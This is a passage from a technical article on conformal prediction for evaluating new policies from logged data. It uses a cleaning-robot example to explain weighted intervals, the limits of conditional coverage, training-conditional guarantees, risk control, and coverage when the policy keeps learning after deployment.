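Recent papers develop methods of this kind for covariate shift. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* cites two doubly robust constructions with guarantees that hold in the limit as the log grows. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) chooses weights that make the average predicted loss in the calibration data match the average in a sample from the target distribution. This protects against wrong weights if the model of the loss is good. *Multiply Robust Conformal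 Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (2025) treats an unknown covariate shift as a missing-data problem. None of these methods has a guarantee that holds exactly in short logs.

### Intervals for a whole range of weights

An engineer who doubts the weights can also compute an interval that remains valid for every plausible set of weights. This idea comes from sensitivity analysis, which measures how large an error would have to be to change a conclusion. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) combined sensitivity analysis with conformal prediction for cases where an unrecorded cause may have influenced the choice of treatment. They assume a limit on how strongly such a cause can change the odds of treatment, which gives each weight a lower and an upper bound.

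Suppose the robot's engineer has estimated a quick rate of 50% but allows each weight to be too high or too low by a factor of Γ. In the worst case for the bound of 4, all the weights at costs up to 4 are too high and all those at a cost of 10 are too low. With a long log, the weighted share at costs up to 4 is then

0.918/Γ / (0.918/Γ + 0.082·Γ).

For Γ = 2, the share can be anywhere from 74% to 98%, a range that includes the true value of 82%. The cautious 90% bound is then 10 rather than 4. The lowest possible share falls below 90% once Γ exceeds 1.12, so the bound of 4 depends on the weights being accurate to within about 12%. It is useful to report this tolerance with the bound.

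Such ranges widen quickly in long episodes, because the errors at each step multiply. If each action ratio may be wrong by 5%, the weight of a 20-step episode may be wrong by a factor of 2.7. No factor is large enough in the earlier variant where an operator never allowed quick work on wet floors, because the log contains none of the episodes that matter most and no finite weight can represent them.

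Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, extend this approach from intervals to a band for the next outcome's whole distribution function. They place a lower and an upper limit on every weight, then compute the band's edges from the most extreme weights within those limits, as in the formula above. If the limits contain all the true weights with probability 95%, the band contains a calibrated distribution function with at least the same probability. A 90% prediction interval taken from the band's outer edges then covers at least 85% of outcomes, because the 10% and 5% error rates add up.

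Three versions were tested on simulated data with five context variables and a covariate shift. One used regression errors as scores, one grouped similar contexts into bins, and one used isotonic regression, which assumes only that outcomes tend to rise with the model's prediction. The table shows the average coverage of 90% intervals.

| Version | No weights | True weights | Estimated weights | Range of weights |
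|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression errors | 83.3% | 90.7% | 91.3% | 95.3% |
| Bins | 87.8% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| Isotonic regression | 86.0% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 97.1% |

In this simulation, estimated weights worked about as well as the true ones, so the extra caution was unnecessary. It would help where the weights are harder to estimate, provided the limits contain the true weights. Jonkers and Ziegel derive the limits from the confidence intervals of a fitted model, which are reliable only if the sample is large and the model has the right form. A model that omits the wet floor would produce narrow limits around the wrong weights. Their robust bands also require weights that do not depend on the outcome, so the bands apply to fixed treatments, or to a policy whose action is already known, but not directly to COPP.

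## What does 90% coverage promise about a particular episode or context?

Even with exact weights, the coverage of a prediction interval is an average. Write D for the calibration data and C(X) for the interval that the engineer computes from D for context X. Then

P(Y in C(X)) = E_D [ E_X [ P(Y in C(X) | X, D) ] ].

The innermost probability is the share of outcomes that the interval covers in one context, given one log. The two expectations average this share over contexts and over the logs that the engineer might have collected. This average can be 90% even if coverage is much lower in the context or with the log that the engineer actually has.

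### Coverage in one context

Suppose 90% of a robot's episodes take place by day and 10% at night. If an interval covers 95% of the outcomes by day and 45% at night, its marginal coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. More than half of the night outcomes would then fall outside the interval, even though its 90% guarantee is valid. The guarantee also depends on the mix of contexts. If half of the episodes took place at night, coverage would drop to 70% with the same policy and interval.

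Barber, Candès and colleagues discuss a similar case in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). A doctor's intervals for the effect of a drug could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still have 95% coverage overall, if those patients make up 4% of the total and the intervals are right for 99% of the rest.

The same effect occurs in the first section's example of the robot and the wet floor. Suppose the target policy works quickly 60% of the time on every floor. Accidents then happen in 30% of wet episodes and 6% of dry ones. With a long log and correct weights, the 80% bound is 4, because 82% of all episodes cost 4 or less. This bound covers 94% of episodes on dry floors but only 70% on wet ones.

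### Why no method can guarantee coverage in every context

Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that when contexts are continuous, no useful interval can guarantee at least 90% coverage in every context for every distribution of the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which we can follow with the floor's moisture as the context.

1. Pick any moisture level x and any cost y, such as a million. Imagine a second world in which a tiny share ε of episodes has a moisture of exactly x and always costs y. All other episodes are as before.
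2. A method with 90% coverage in every context and for every distribution must also work in the second world. There, its interval for x must contain y with probability at least 90%.
3. A log of n episodes contains one of the special episodes with probability at most nε. Without one, nothing distinguishes it from a log of the real world.
4. In the real world, the interval for x must therefore contain y with probability at least 90% − nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, this probability is at least 90%.

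The argument works for every cost y, so the interval for x has infinite length with probability at least 90%. The engineer could do equally well without any data, by returning the whole real line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The result holds even if the real relationship between moisture and cost is smooth, because the method must also work when it is not. It also applies to a change of policy, since a general off-policy method must work when the two policies are the same.

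*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends the impossibility to discrete contexts whose individual probabilities are small compared with 1/n, so recording contexts in categories does not always help. For example, a patient profile may be so detailed that a log of n patients would probably not contain it. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same kind of limit by treating conditional coverage as marginal coverage over a larger family of distributions.

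A weaker demand is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A simple way to meet it is to raise the marginal coverage to 1 − αδ. For groups of at least 10%, that is 99% marginal coverage. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 10% of its episodes. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better if the groups can be any sets of contexts. To get shorter intervals, the engineer has to choose in advance which groups matter.

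### Separate calibration for chosen groups

If the groups do not overlap, the engineer can calibrate each one using only its own episodes. The usual proof then applies within each group, so each has at least 90% coverage. Taufiq and colleagues point out that COPP can be run on subgroups in the same way.

For the robot, calibrating all floors together at the 90% level gives a bound of 10, because only 82% of episodes have a cost of 4 or less. Calibrating wet and dry floors separately on a long log gives a bound of 10 for wet floors and 4 for dry ones. The engineer can see from the separate bounds, but not from the common one, that the policy is much safer on dry floors.

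The drawback is that each group needs enough data of its own. On dry floors, a cost of 10 still has a weight of 3, so the engineer needs about 27 dry episodes before the method can exclude that cost. In a log with exactly the expected proportions, the bound falls to 4 only with 68 or more dry episodes. A group that makes up 1% of the log would need about 2,700 logged episodes to reach the minimum of 27. Dividing a continuous context into bins works the same way, but coverage can still be uneven within each bin.

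### Coverage over a family of shifts

Real groups often overlap. A patient can be both frail and diabetic, and calibrating on every combination soon leaves too few patients in each. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solve this problem by rewriting conditional coverage. An interval has exactly 1 − α coverage in almost every context if and only if

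E[ f(X) · (1{Y in C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for every function f of the context. They require this only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the result is marginal coverage. If it contains an indicator for each group, the result is coverage in each group, whether or not the groups overlap. A nonnegative f can also represent a shift that makes some contexts more common than before, so the interval keeps its coverage under every such shift in the class.

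The method replaces the single threshold q with one that varies with the context. It fits this threshold by quantile regression on the functions in the class, including the new episode in the fit with a trial score. A randomized version has exactly 1 − α coverage in every group. Without randomization, coverage in a group G is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(X in G)).

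With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration episodes, the excess coverage is at most 2 percentage points for a group making up 10% of the population. For a group making up 1%, the formula allows an excess of 20 points, which is no useful limit at the 90% level because coverage cannot exceed 100%. In 2023 simulations, ordinary quantile regression on the same group indicators could cover far too few outcomes even in fairly large samples, while Gibbs and colleagues' method kept its coverage.

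Their shifts change only the distribution of contexts, but a new policy changes the distribution of returns within each context. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows for this with classes of weights that depend on both the context and the outcome. The robot example fits this setting well. If the target policy works quickly in a share s of episodes, the outcome weight is

w(y) = s · P(y | quick)/P_b(y) + (1 − s) · P(y | careful)/P_b(y),

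where P_b is the distribution under the logging policy. The weights for all values of s are therefore mixtures of two functions. A set calibrated for both functions would have approximately the right coverage for every target policy, but the engineer would again need an outcome model to compute them.

Another option is to give more weight to calibration episodes whose contexts are close to the new context x. Tibshirani and colleagues suggested this use of weighted conformal prediction, which guarantees average coverage in a neighbourhood of x instead of coverage at x itself. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), such local weights keep marginal coverage under a covariate shift if they match the importance weights on average.

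### Conditional coverage in the limit

The impossibility theorem concerns guarantees without assumptions. With assumptions, Taufiq and colleagues prove that COPP's conditional coverage approaches its target as the training and calibration sets grow. For any fixed margin, the probability that a new context has coverage more than that margin below 1 − α tends to zero. Their result has three conditions:

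- The weight error tends to zero.
- Near the two quantiles that form the interval, the density of the return under the target policy stays between two positive limits.
- The estimated quantiles converge to the true quantiles under the target policy.

Taufiq and colleagues call the last condition "rather strong", and meeting it requires good weights. The quantile models in their synthetic experiments described the old policy, so the theorem does not apply to those intervals. The robot example also violates the density condition, because its cost can take only three values. The result holds only in the limit, so it cannot show that a particular log is long enough for a particular patient.

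### Coverage with one log

An engineer usually collects one log and uses the resulting interval in many later episodes. The relevant coverage is therefore the coverage given that log, called training-conditional coverage. If chance variation in the log makes this coverage too low, it stays too low for all the later episodes.

For unweighted split conformal prediction, the distribution of this coverage is known exactly if the episodes are independent and no scores are tied. For each calibration score, the share of the population with a score at or below it is uniform between 0 and 1, and the interval's coverage is the k-th smallest of these shares. The coverage therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whose variance is about α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

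With 100 calibration episodes and a target of 90%, coverage averages 90.1% across logs, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. About 45% of logs give coverage below 90%, and 5.5% below 85%. With 1,000 episodes, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points.

This result relies on splitting the data. Full conformal prediction uses the whole log for both fitting and calibration, and it has the same marginal guarantee. But Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which its coverage is zero for a fraction of logs close to α. Although the score is highly artificial, it shows that a 90% marginal guarantee alone does not rule out intervals that always fail for nearly one log in ten.

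### Why weighting widens the spread

Weighting makes coverage vary more from log to log, because a few heavily weighted episodes can move the threshold far. In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) tested four standard datasets with a target of 80% and found that very low and very high coverage were both more common with the weighted method under a shift than with the ordinary method without one.

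For long logs and continuous scores, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* proves that the variance of this coverage follows the formula given earlier for the weighted share of outcomes within a bound. The formula covers a change of policy if we treat the action as part of the context and use action weights. It assumes the threshold leaves out the new episode's own weight, so the engineer does not need to know that episode's action. The robot's action weights are 0.5 and 3, with a mean square of 2. Suppose the robot's costs were continuous. With 100 episodes and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage would be 4.2 points if misses were equally likely after both actions, and 5.1 points if they happened only after quick work. The second case is more realistic for a risky new policy.

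With the actual costs and COPP's true outcome weights, the 90% bound from 100 logged episodes is almost always 10. In about 6% of logs, however, at most two episodes end in an accident and the bound is 4. An engineer with one of these logs has a bound that covers only 82% of episodes, even though coverage averages 99% over all logs.

### Guarantees for most logs

Taufiq and colleagues left open how to control this variation in coverage between logs under a shift. For contextual bandits, Wan and colleagues solved this problem with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that coverage is at least 1 − α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of logs.

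The method starts with rejection sampling, which leaves M calibration episodes that follow the target policy's distribution. If an interval's true miss rate were α, the number of misses among these episodes would be binomial with M trials and probability α. The method finds the largest k for which the probability of k or fewer misses is at most δ. The threshold is the (M − k)-th smallest score, so at most k calibration episodes lie outside the interval. With M = 100, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, k is 4, and the threshold is the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st.

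The rule gives a finite threshold once 0.9^M is at most 0.05, where M is the number of kept episodes, so it needs at least 29. An older rule, which raises the target level of split conformal prediction by √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)), needs 150. From 100 logged episodes, the robot's engineer keeps about 33 and uses the largest cost among them. Rejection sampling keeps every accident, so the bound is too low only when the log contains no accidents, which happens in about 0.2% of logs.

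In Wan and colleagues' 2025 simulation of the stronger guarantee, lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.01 made the intervals only moderately longer. When the logging policy is unknown, the guaranteed coverage falls by the weight error of the scaled action weights, as it does for marginal coverage.

Other work keeps all the episodes and weights them. Pournaderi and Xiang proved the first bounds of this kind for covariate shift, but their bounds contain an unspecified constant, so an engineer cannot use them to certify an interval. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* removes the constant with a simpler argument. If coverage is too low by a given amount, the threshold must lie below a fixed quantile of the new distribution. This can happen only if one weighted average computed from the log is far from its expected value, and one concentration inequality limits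 how likely that is.

The table shows how much data each method needs before it can give a finite 90% bound that is valid for 95% of logs. The figures use the robot's action weights and assume they are known.

| Method | Logged episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Pournaderi and Xiang, unspecified constant set to zero | about 7,900 |
| Later bound, using only the largest weight | about 1,350 |
| Later bound, using the mean squared weight and the average of the largest weights | about 200 |
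| Wan and colleagues, rejection sampling | about 87 on average |

Selection needs the least data here because the binomial rule is exact, while the other methods use inequalities that allow for worse cases. With 1,000 logged episodes, the engineer would have to aim for about 94% coverage to guarantee 90% using the best of the weighted methods.

Each of these guarantees applies only at one coverage level chosen in advance, except for Pournaderi and Xiang's. For long logs, Pournaderi and Xiang derive corrections that hold at a range of levels at once, so an engineer can report 80%, 90% and 95% bounds from the same log and be confident in all of them.

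### How often and how badly an episode exceeds its bound

Even if the engineer has a good log and the same coverage in every context, a 90% upper bound limits how often the cost exceeds it, not by how much. At 1,000 episodes a day, about 100 can exceed the bound every day without violating the guarantee, and these may be the 100 most harmful.

The misses can also cluster. If the robot's floor is wet for whole days at a time, a bound of 4 fails in about 300 of 1,000 episodes on a wet day and 60 on a dry one. Using the same calibration log for every new episode has a similar effect. With 99 calibration episodes and continuous scores, the number of misses on a day with 1,000 new episodes has a standard deviation of 31, compared with 9.5 if each episode independently had a 10% chance of a miss.

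Choosing a smaller α raises the promised coverage, but it requires much more data. The next table gives the number of logged episodes needed before a conformal interval can exclude any outcome at all, and before it can exclude one with a weight of 3 or 60.

| α | Expected misses per 1,000 episodes, at most | No change of policy | Outcome weight 3 | Outcome weight 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 27 | 540 |
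| 1% | 10 | 99 | 297 | 5,940 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 2,997 | 59,940 |

An engineer who accepts only one miss a year, or one in 365,000 episodes, would need about 1.1 million logged episodes to exclude an outcome with a weight of 3. For very rare accidents, a log of realistic length is too short to give a distribution-free bound tighter than the worst possible outcome.

Calibrating separately for each outcome is another way to keep the misses from all being accidents. The robot's 80% bound of 4 is valid, yet it misses every accident. Taufiq and colleagues describe a version of COPP whose set must contain outcome y in at least 90% of the episodes that end in y. On the Microsoft Ranking data, this version met its target for each outcome, which ordinary COPP may fail to do. Without any context, the robot's set would have to include every possible cost, so the method is informative only when the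 context gives some warning of an accident.

### Controlling an expected loss

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and others published in 2024, takes severity into account by replacing the miss rate with an expected loss. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, summarize the method and extend it. The user chooses a loss L(λ) that can only fall as a control parameter λ rises, and a limit α on its expected value. If the loss is never negative and never exceeds B, the method picks the smallest λ for which

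(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands for the new episode's unknown loss, which the method assumes is as large as possible. If the data are exchangeable, the expected loss of the new episode is at most α. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to ordinary split conformal prediction.

For the robot, λ can be the money the owner sets aside for each episode, and the loss can be the part of the cost that this money does not cover. Suppose the owner accepts an average shortfall of 0.5. With a long log, correctly weighted for the target policy, the rule requires 0.18 × (10 − λ) to be at most 0.5, so λ is about 7.2. If an accident cost 100 instead of 10, the 80% prediction bound would still be 4, but λ would rise to about 97.

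The method needs a known maximum loss, and a larger maximum requires more logged episodes. If an episode could lose up to 500, the engineer would need at least 999 logged episodes to keep the expected loss below 0.5, even if none of them had any loss. The guarantee is still an average over contexts and logs, so small losses by day can offset severe losses at night, just as good coverage by day can offset misses at night.

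### When an average is enough

Many decisions concern a whole population, and for these a marginal guarantee can be the right one. A company that switches all its robots to a new policy must plan for how many episodes will exceed the bound. If it fixed the policy before computing the bound, 90% marginal coverage limits the expected number to 100 in every 1,000, however the misses are spread over contexts. Prinster and colleagues similarly define safety as a limit on the expected loss averaged over contexts and actions.

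Marginal coverage also takes less data and doesn't require choosing groups. Requiring 90% coverage separately in each of 20 equally common groups multiplies the minimum log length by about 20 and may not reduce the total number of misses. If misses are equally harmful in every context and the mix of contexts is stable, the company may prefer to use its data for a more precise overall bound.

The argument is weaker when the misses affect different people. A hospital can use marginal coverage to plan how many beds it needs for complications under a new treatment policy, but a doctor advising one frail patient needs at least an interval calibrated on frail patients.

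## Does the guarantee survive if the policy keeps learning after deployment?

The guarantees so far assume that the target policy does not depend on the calibration outcomes. A robot that keeps learning violates this assumption. If it works more carefully after an accident and more quickly after a good episode, its next policy depends on the same outcomes that set the width of the interval.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call this situation feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Their main example is a protein engineer who measures the brightness of some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses it to choose the next protein to make. The choice depends on earlier measurements, but a given protein's brightness does not depend on why the engineer chose it. The robot example fits this description if we treat the action as part of the context,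 because learning changes how often the robot works quickly but not the consequences of doing so.

An ordinary importance weight compares two fixed policies. But when the robot learns from the log, the target policy depends on which episodes the log contains. If the new episode were swapped with a logged one, the robot would have learned from different data and ended up with a different policy.

### A case with two episodes

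Suppose the robot's first policy works quickly with probability 0.2. Its second policy works quickly with probability 0.6 if the first episode cost at most 4, and 0.1 if it cost 10. The robot works quickly in two episodes, the first costing 10 and the second costing 1.

As in the proof for weighted conformal prediction, someone shows the engineer both episodes in shuffled order and asks which one is new, meaning which came second. There are two possible orderings:

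- If the accident came first, the robot chose quick work with probability 0.2 and then, after the accident, with probability 0.1. The product is 0.02.
- If the accident came second, the robot chose quick work with probability 0.2 and then, after a cheap episode, with probability 0.6. The product is 0.12.

Quick work costs 10 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.5. These probabilities appear in both orderings and cancel, so the probability that the accident is the new episode is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.02) = 0.857. In 1,000 such pairs of episodes, about 18 have a quick episode costing 1 followed by a quick accident, and only 3 have the reverse order, because the robot seldom works quickly after an accident.

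The ordinary ratio gives a different answer. Under the second policy, the robot worked quickly with probability 0.1, so both episodes get a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and a normalized weight of 0.5. This is wrong because the 0.1 already depends on the order. The robot used that probability only because the accident came first, and in the reverse order both weights would have been 3. The proof requires the probability of each ordering given the unordered pair, which must be calculated with the policy the robot would have had in that ordering.

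These weights apply once the robot has chosen its action. To make a prediction before that choice, the engineer can compute a bound for each action and use the larger one. With a model of the outcome distribution, the engineer can instead sum over the actions. If one episode has a cost of 10, the other has a cost of 1, and the actions are unknown, this sum gives a probability of 0.74 that the accident is the new episode. Ordinary outcome weights, computed for the policy in use after the accident, give 0.32.

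### From one update to many

Fannjiang and colleagues solved the problem for a single update. In their method, the weight of episode i is

wᵢ = π₋ᵢ(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ is the policy that the robot would have learned from all the other episodes, including the new one. In the two-episode case, the weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the accident and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the cheap episode, which again gives 0.857. With these weights, coverage is at least 1 − α for a log of any length. The proof requires that all logged episodes come from one fixed policy and that the learning rule ignores their order. The new episode's cost affects what the robot would have learned, so the engineer has to recompute the policies for every candidate cost.

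Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, allowed any number of updates. The following year, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved a general theorem for any joint density f of the past and new episodes. The probability that the new episode is zᵢ, given the unordered set, is

pᵢ = (sum of f over all orderings that end in zᵢ) / (sum of f over all orderings).

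This is the definition of conditional probability. Exchangeability makes every ordering equally likely, so pᵢ = 1/(n + 1), and weighted exchangeability reduces pᵢ to a normalized importance weight. Prinster and colleagues point out that these conditions only make the formula easier to compute. An interval that uses the exact pᵢ as weights, with the new episode's weight placed at infinity, covers the new episode's return with probability at least 1 − α even if neither condition holds.

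For a learning policy, f is a product of action probabilities and environment factors. Each action probability is computed from the episodes earlier in the ordering. If the environment does not change, its factors are the same in every ordering and cancel, so the engineer needs only the learning rule and its action probabilities, not an outcome model.

When the policy keeps learning, the overlap condition applies to whole orderings of the episodes. If the learning rule could have produced the actions only in the order in which they occurred, the new episode gets all the weight and the interval is infinite.

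### Too many orderings

Ten past episodes and one new one have 11! orderings, or about 40 million. For each ordering, the engineer would have to work out what the robot would have learned after every episode. There are fewer orderings to check if several episodes came from the first policy, because the order of those episodes does not matter. If five of the ten did, 332,640 orderings remain. But with 100 episodes from the first policy, four collected after updates and one new one, there are about 11.6 billion.

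Nair and Janson avoid the full sum without losing the guarantee. For a candidate cost, their method works as follows:

1. Add the candidate to the data as the last episode, and draw m random reorderings of all the episodes.
2. Weight the original order and each reordering by its probability under the learning rule, with a correction if some reorderings were more likely to be drawn than others.
3. Add up the normalized weights of the orderings whose last episode has a score at least as high as the candidate's. The total is the candidate's p-value.
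4. Keep the candidate if its p-value is above α.

The true cost has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α, whatever the number of reorderings. Using fewer reorderings widens the interval but keeps it valid. With equal weights, for example, the method needs at least nine reorderings to exclude any candidate cost at the 90% level. With ten past episodes and 99 reorderings, the engineer would compute about 1,000 policy updates for each candidate cost. The method also covers episodes with many decisions if start states do not depend on earlier episodes, because a whole episode can then count as one step.

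Prinster and colleagues instead use an approximation that keeps the action probabilities for the last d episodes and drops the older ones. With d = 3, this reduces the 11.6 billion arrangements above to about 1.1 million. If the first policy chose uniformly, as in their protein experiments, its probabilities are the same in every ordering, so dropping them changes nothing. Dropping the probabilities from updated policies does introduce an error, and in those experiments a larger d tended to improve coverage in later rounds. The robot's first policy was not uniform, so the engineer should divide each remaining probability by the first policy's probability of the same action.

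In their later work on policy control, Prinster and colleagues treat all past episodes as draws from one mixture of the past policies. The weight is then the new policy's action probability divided by the average of the past policies' probabilities for that action.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses Sinkhorn scaling, a standard algorithm for adjusting the row and column sums of a matrix. The matrix has one row for each policy and one column for each episode, and each entry is the probability that the policy gives to that episode's action. The algorithm divides every row by its sum, then every column by its sum, and repeats this until all the sums are 1, as they would be in an ordering that matched each row with exactly one column. The last row contains the approximate weights.

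To compare the approximations, suppose the robot worked quickly with probability 0.2 under its first policy, 0.4 under its second and 0.6 under its third, regardless of the costs. The short log has one episode per policy, and one of the three was quick. The longer log has ten episodes from each of the first two policies and one new episode from the third, and seven of the 21 were quick. The table shows the probability that the new episode was quick.

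| Method | 3 episodes | 21 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 62.1% | 63.7% |
| Last position only | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mixture of past policies | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| Sinkhorn scaling | 52.1% | 62.2% |

Counting only the last position treats every past episode as if it came from the first policy, which least often worked quickly. Counting the last two positions would be exact for the short log. The Sinkhorn weights are too even in the short log but improve quickly as the log grows.

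Guo and colleagues compared the Sinkhorn weights with the exact ones on 70 and 80 breast-cancer records. The total variation distance between them was about 0.001 in both cases. With the Sinkhorn weights, the estimated share of missed cancers was 2.6% instead of 2.4% for 70 records and 2.5% instead of 2.3% for 80, a relative gap of about 7%.

The exact weights in that test, like those in the table, reorder only the data and hold the learned policies fixed, so they ignore how a different order would have changed the policies. In the two-episode case, Sinkhorn scaling with fixed policies gives 0.5 instead of 0.857, an error of 0.357. Counting recent positions does better there because it recomputes the policy for those positions, and even d = 1 gives the exact answer. Guo and colleagues also compared their weights with exact weights computed by relearning the policy for every ordering, and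 found a difference of only 0.0013 over five rounds of ten records. Fixing the policies probably adds little error when each record barely affects what the policy learns, but it can add a lot when one accident changes the policy sharply.

### Keeping calibration episodes out of the learning

An engineer who plans a single update can avoid the feedback by learning the new policy from one half of the log and calibrating on the other half, as Zhang and colleagues did with the short-video data. The new policy is fixed given the first half, so ordinary weights are correct.

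If the policy is updated many times, the engineer can set aside some new episodes at random and never let the robot learn from them. Reordering these episodes doesn't change any policy, so fixed-policy weights are exact and the engineer doesn't need to rerun the learning. The episodes still come from many different policies, so the engineer has to sum over orderings or approximate the sum. The robot also learns more slowly because it can't use the reserved episodes, including any accidents in them.

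This separation fails if the engineer uses the calibrated intervals to choose the next policy, because the policy then depends on the calibration data again. In their policy-control paper, Prinster and colleagues warn that this voids the coverage guarantee.

### Which guarantees need exact weights

The coverage theorems of Fannjiang and colleagues and of Prinster and colleagues hold for logs of any length, but only with exact weights. Nair and Janson's method needs only a random sample of orderings, though it too requires the exact learning rule. The approximations based on recent positions, a mixture or Sinkhorn scaling do not guarantee full coverage. By the argument for estimated weights, their coverage loss is at most the average total variation distance between the approximate and exact weights. The engineer cannot compute the exact weights for a long log, and so does not know how large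 the loss is.

Guo and colleagues prove that the guarantee for their risk limits holds as the log grows. The proof requires, among other conditions, that every policy give each action some minimum probability and that the policies settle, on average, near one reference policy. The second condition excludes a policy that keeps changing by large amounts.

Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested the recent-position approximation on protein design. An algorithm started with 32 measured proteins and repeatedly chose a new one that its model predicted to be bright. With d = 2, coverage stayed above the target in all five rounds on two datasets, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-update method fell below it. In a longer test with neural networks, d = 3 and d = 4 kept the target coverage for ten rounds, but some intervals were infinitely wide. Limiting how far the algorithm could move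 from its earlier choices made the intervals finite without losing coverage.

Even with exact weights, coverage is guaranteed only on average over all the histories that the learning process could have produced. Suppose the robot switches from 20% to 60% quick work only if its first 100 episodes contain at most two accidents. The switch happens in about 6% of histories. In almost all of these, the exactly weighted 90% bound is 4, which covers only 82% of episodes under the new, riskier policy, because logs with few enough accidents to trigger the switch also produce a low bound. The guarantee still holds, with coverage of about 94% over all histories, because the robot usually keeps the old policy.

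### Adjusting the level after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take an approach that requires no weights. Their method changes the nominal error rate after each episode, depending on whether the last interval contained the outcome. If αₜ is the rate for episode t, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the rate by 0.009, which widens later intervals, and a covered episode raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels out nine covered episodes.

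When αₜ falls below 0, the interval contains every possible outcome, so the next episode cannot be a miss and the rate rises again. When αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty, so the next episode is a miss and the rate falls. The rate therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up the updates over T episodes shows that αₜ has moved in total by ηT times the difference between the target and the average miss rate. Since the total movement is limited, so is the difference:

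|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + η) / (ηT).

With a starting rate of 0.1, a step of 0.01 and 10,000 episodes, the right-hand side is 0.91/100 = 0.0091, so the average miss rate is within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, whether the policy learns, the gripper wears out or the floor changes. The bound is looser over fewer episodes, at 9.1 percentage points for 1,000 and 91 for 100. A larger step tightens it but makes the intervals fluctuate more.

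The method can help when nobody knows how the data will change. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès applied it to daily stock-market volatility, with a target of 90% coverage. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance variation around that target on four stocks where a fixed error rate clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

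*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it concerns coverage averaged over a stream of data. A long-run average does not guarantee any level of coverage for the next episode.

Suppose the robot switches to 60% quick work while the engineer keeps a long log from the old policy as calibration data. The bound is 4 as long as αₜ is between 0.06 and 0.18, and it rises to 10 when αₜ falls below 0.06. If αₜ starts at 0.1, that drop takes about 50 episodes on average, nine of which end in an accident. From then on, the bound is 10 for up to nine episodes after an accident, then returns to 4 until the next one. In the long run, the bound is 4 in 56% of episodes, which have an 18% chance of a miss, and 10 in the other 44%, where misses don't occur. The average miss rate is therefore 10%, although the risk of an accident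 is 18% in every episode.

Adaptive conformal inference also needs outcomes from the running policy, so it cannot be used to evaluate a policy before deployment. In 2024, Prinster and colleagues compared it with their own weighted method on active learning, in which a model selects the data points it is most uncertain about. Over 70 steps, the coverage of adaptive conformal inference fell below the target, while their method with d = 3 kept the target coverage. This result is consistent with the long-run bound, which is uninformative over 70 steps with a step size of 0.01.

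### Use in safe reinforcement learning

Several recent reinforcement learning methods use adaptive updates because the data change as the policy acts. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) concerns environments with an unknown property that stays fixed within an episode. The environment's response to an action is therefore stable during the episode, but the mix of states and actions changes, so after a warm-up phase the method uses adaptive conformal inference to set the size of its prediction regions.

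*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) trains a language-model agent to keep its computing costs low while meeting a reliability target. It updates the policy together with a threshold that determines which actions the agent may consider. The coverage guarantee holds only in the limit and assumes the policy converges, so it does not apply to a policy that never stops learning.

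*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the adjustment to decide when a controller should switch from its task policy to a safe one. The controller has a learned estimate of how safe each action is, and the score counts only errors that overstate safety. After repeated errors of this kind, the switching threshold rises. If αₜ becomes too small for the number of stored scores, the threshold becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over. An infinitely wide interval is therefore useful here. The controller can sometimes react before any harm occurs, because an estimate can overstate safety without an accident happening. The method still depends on the fallback policy being safe.
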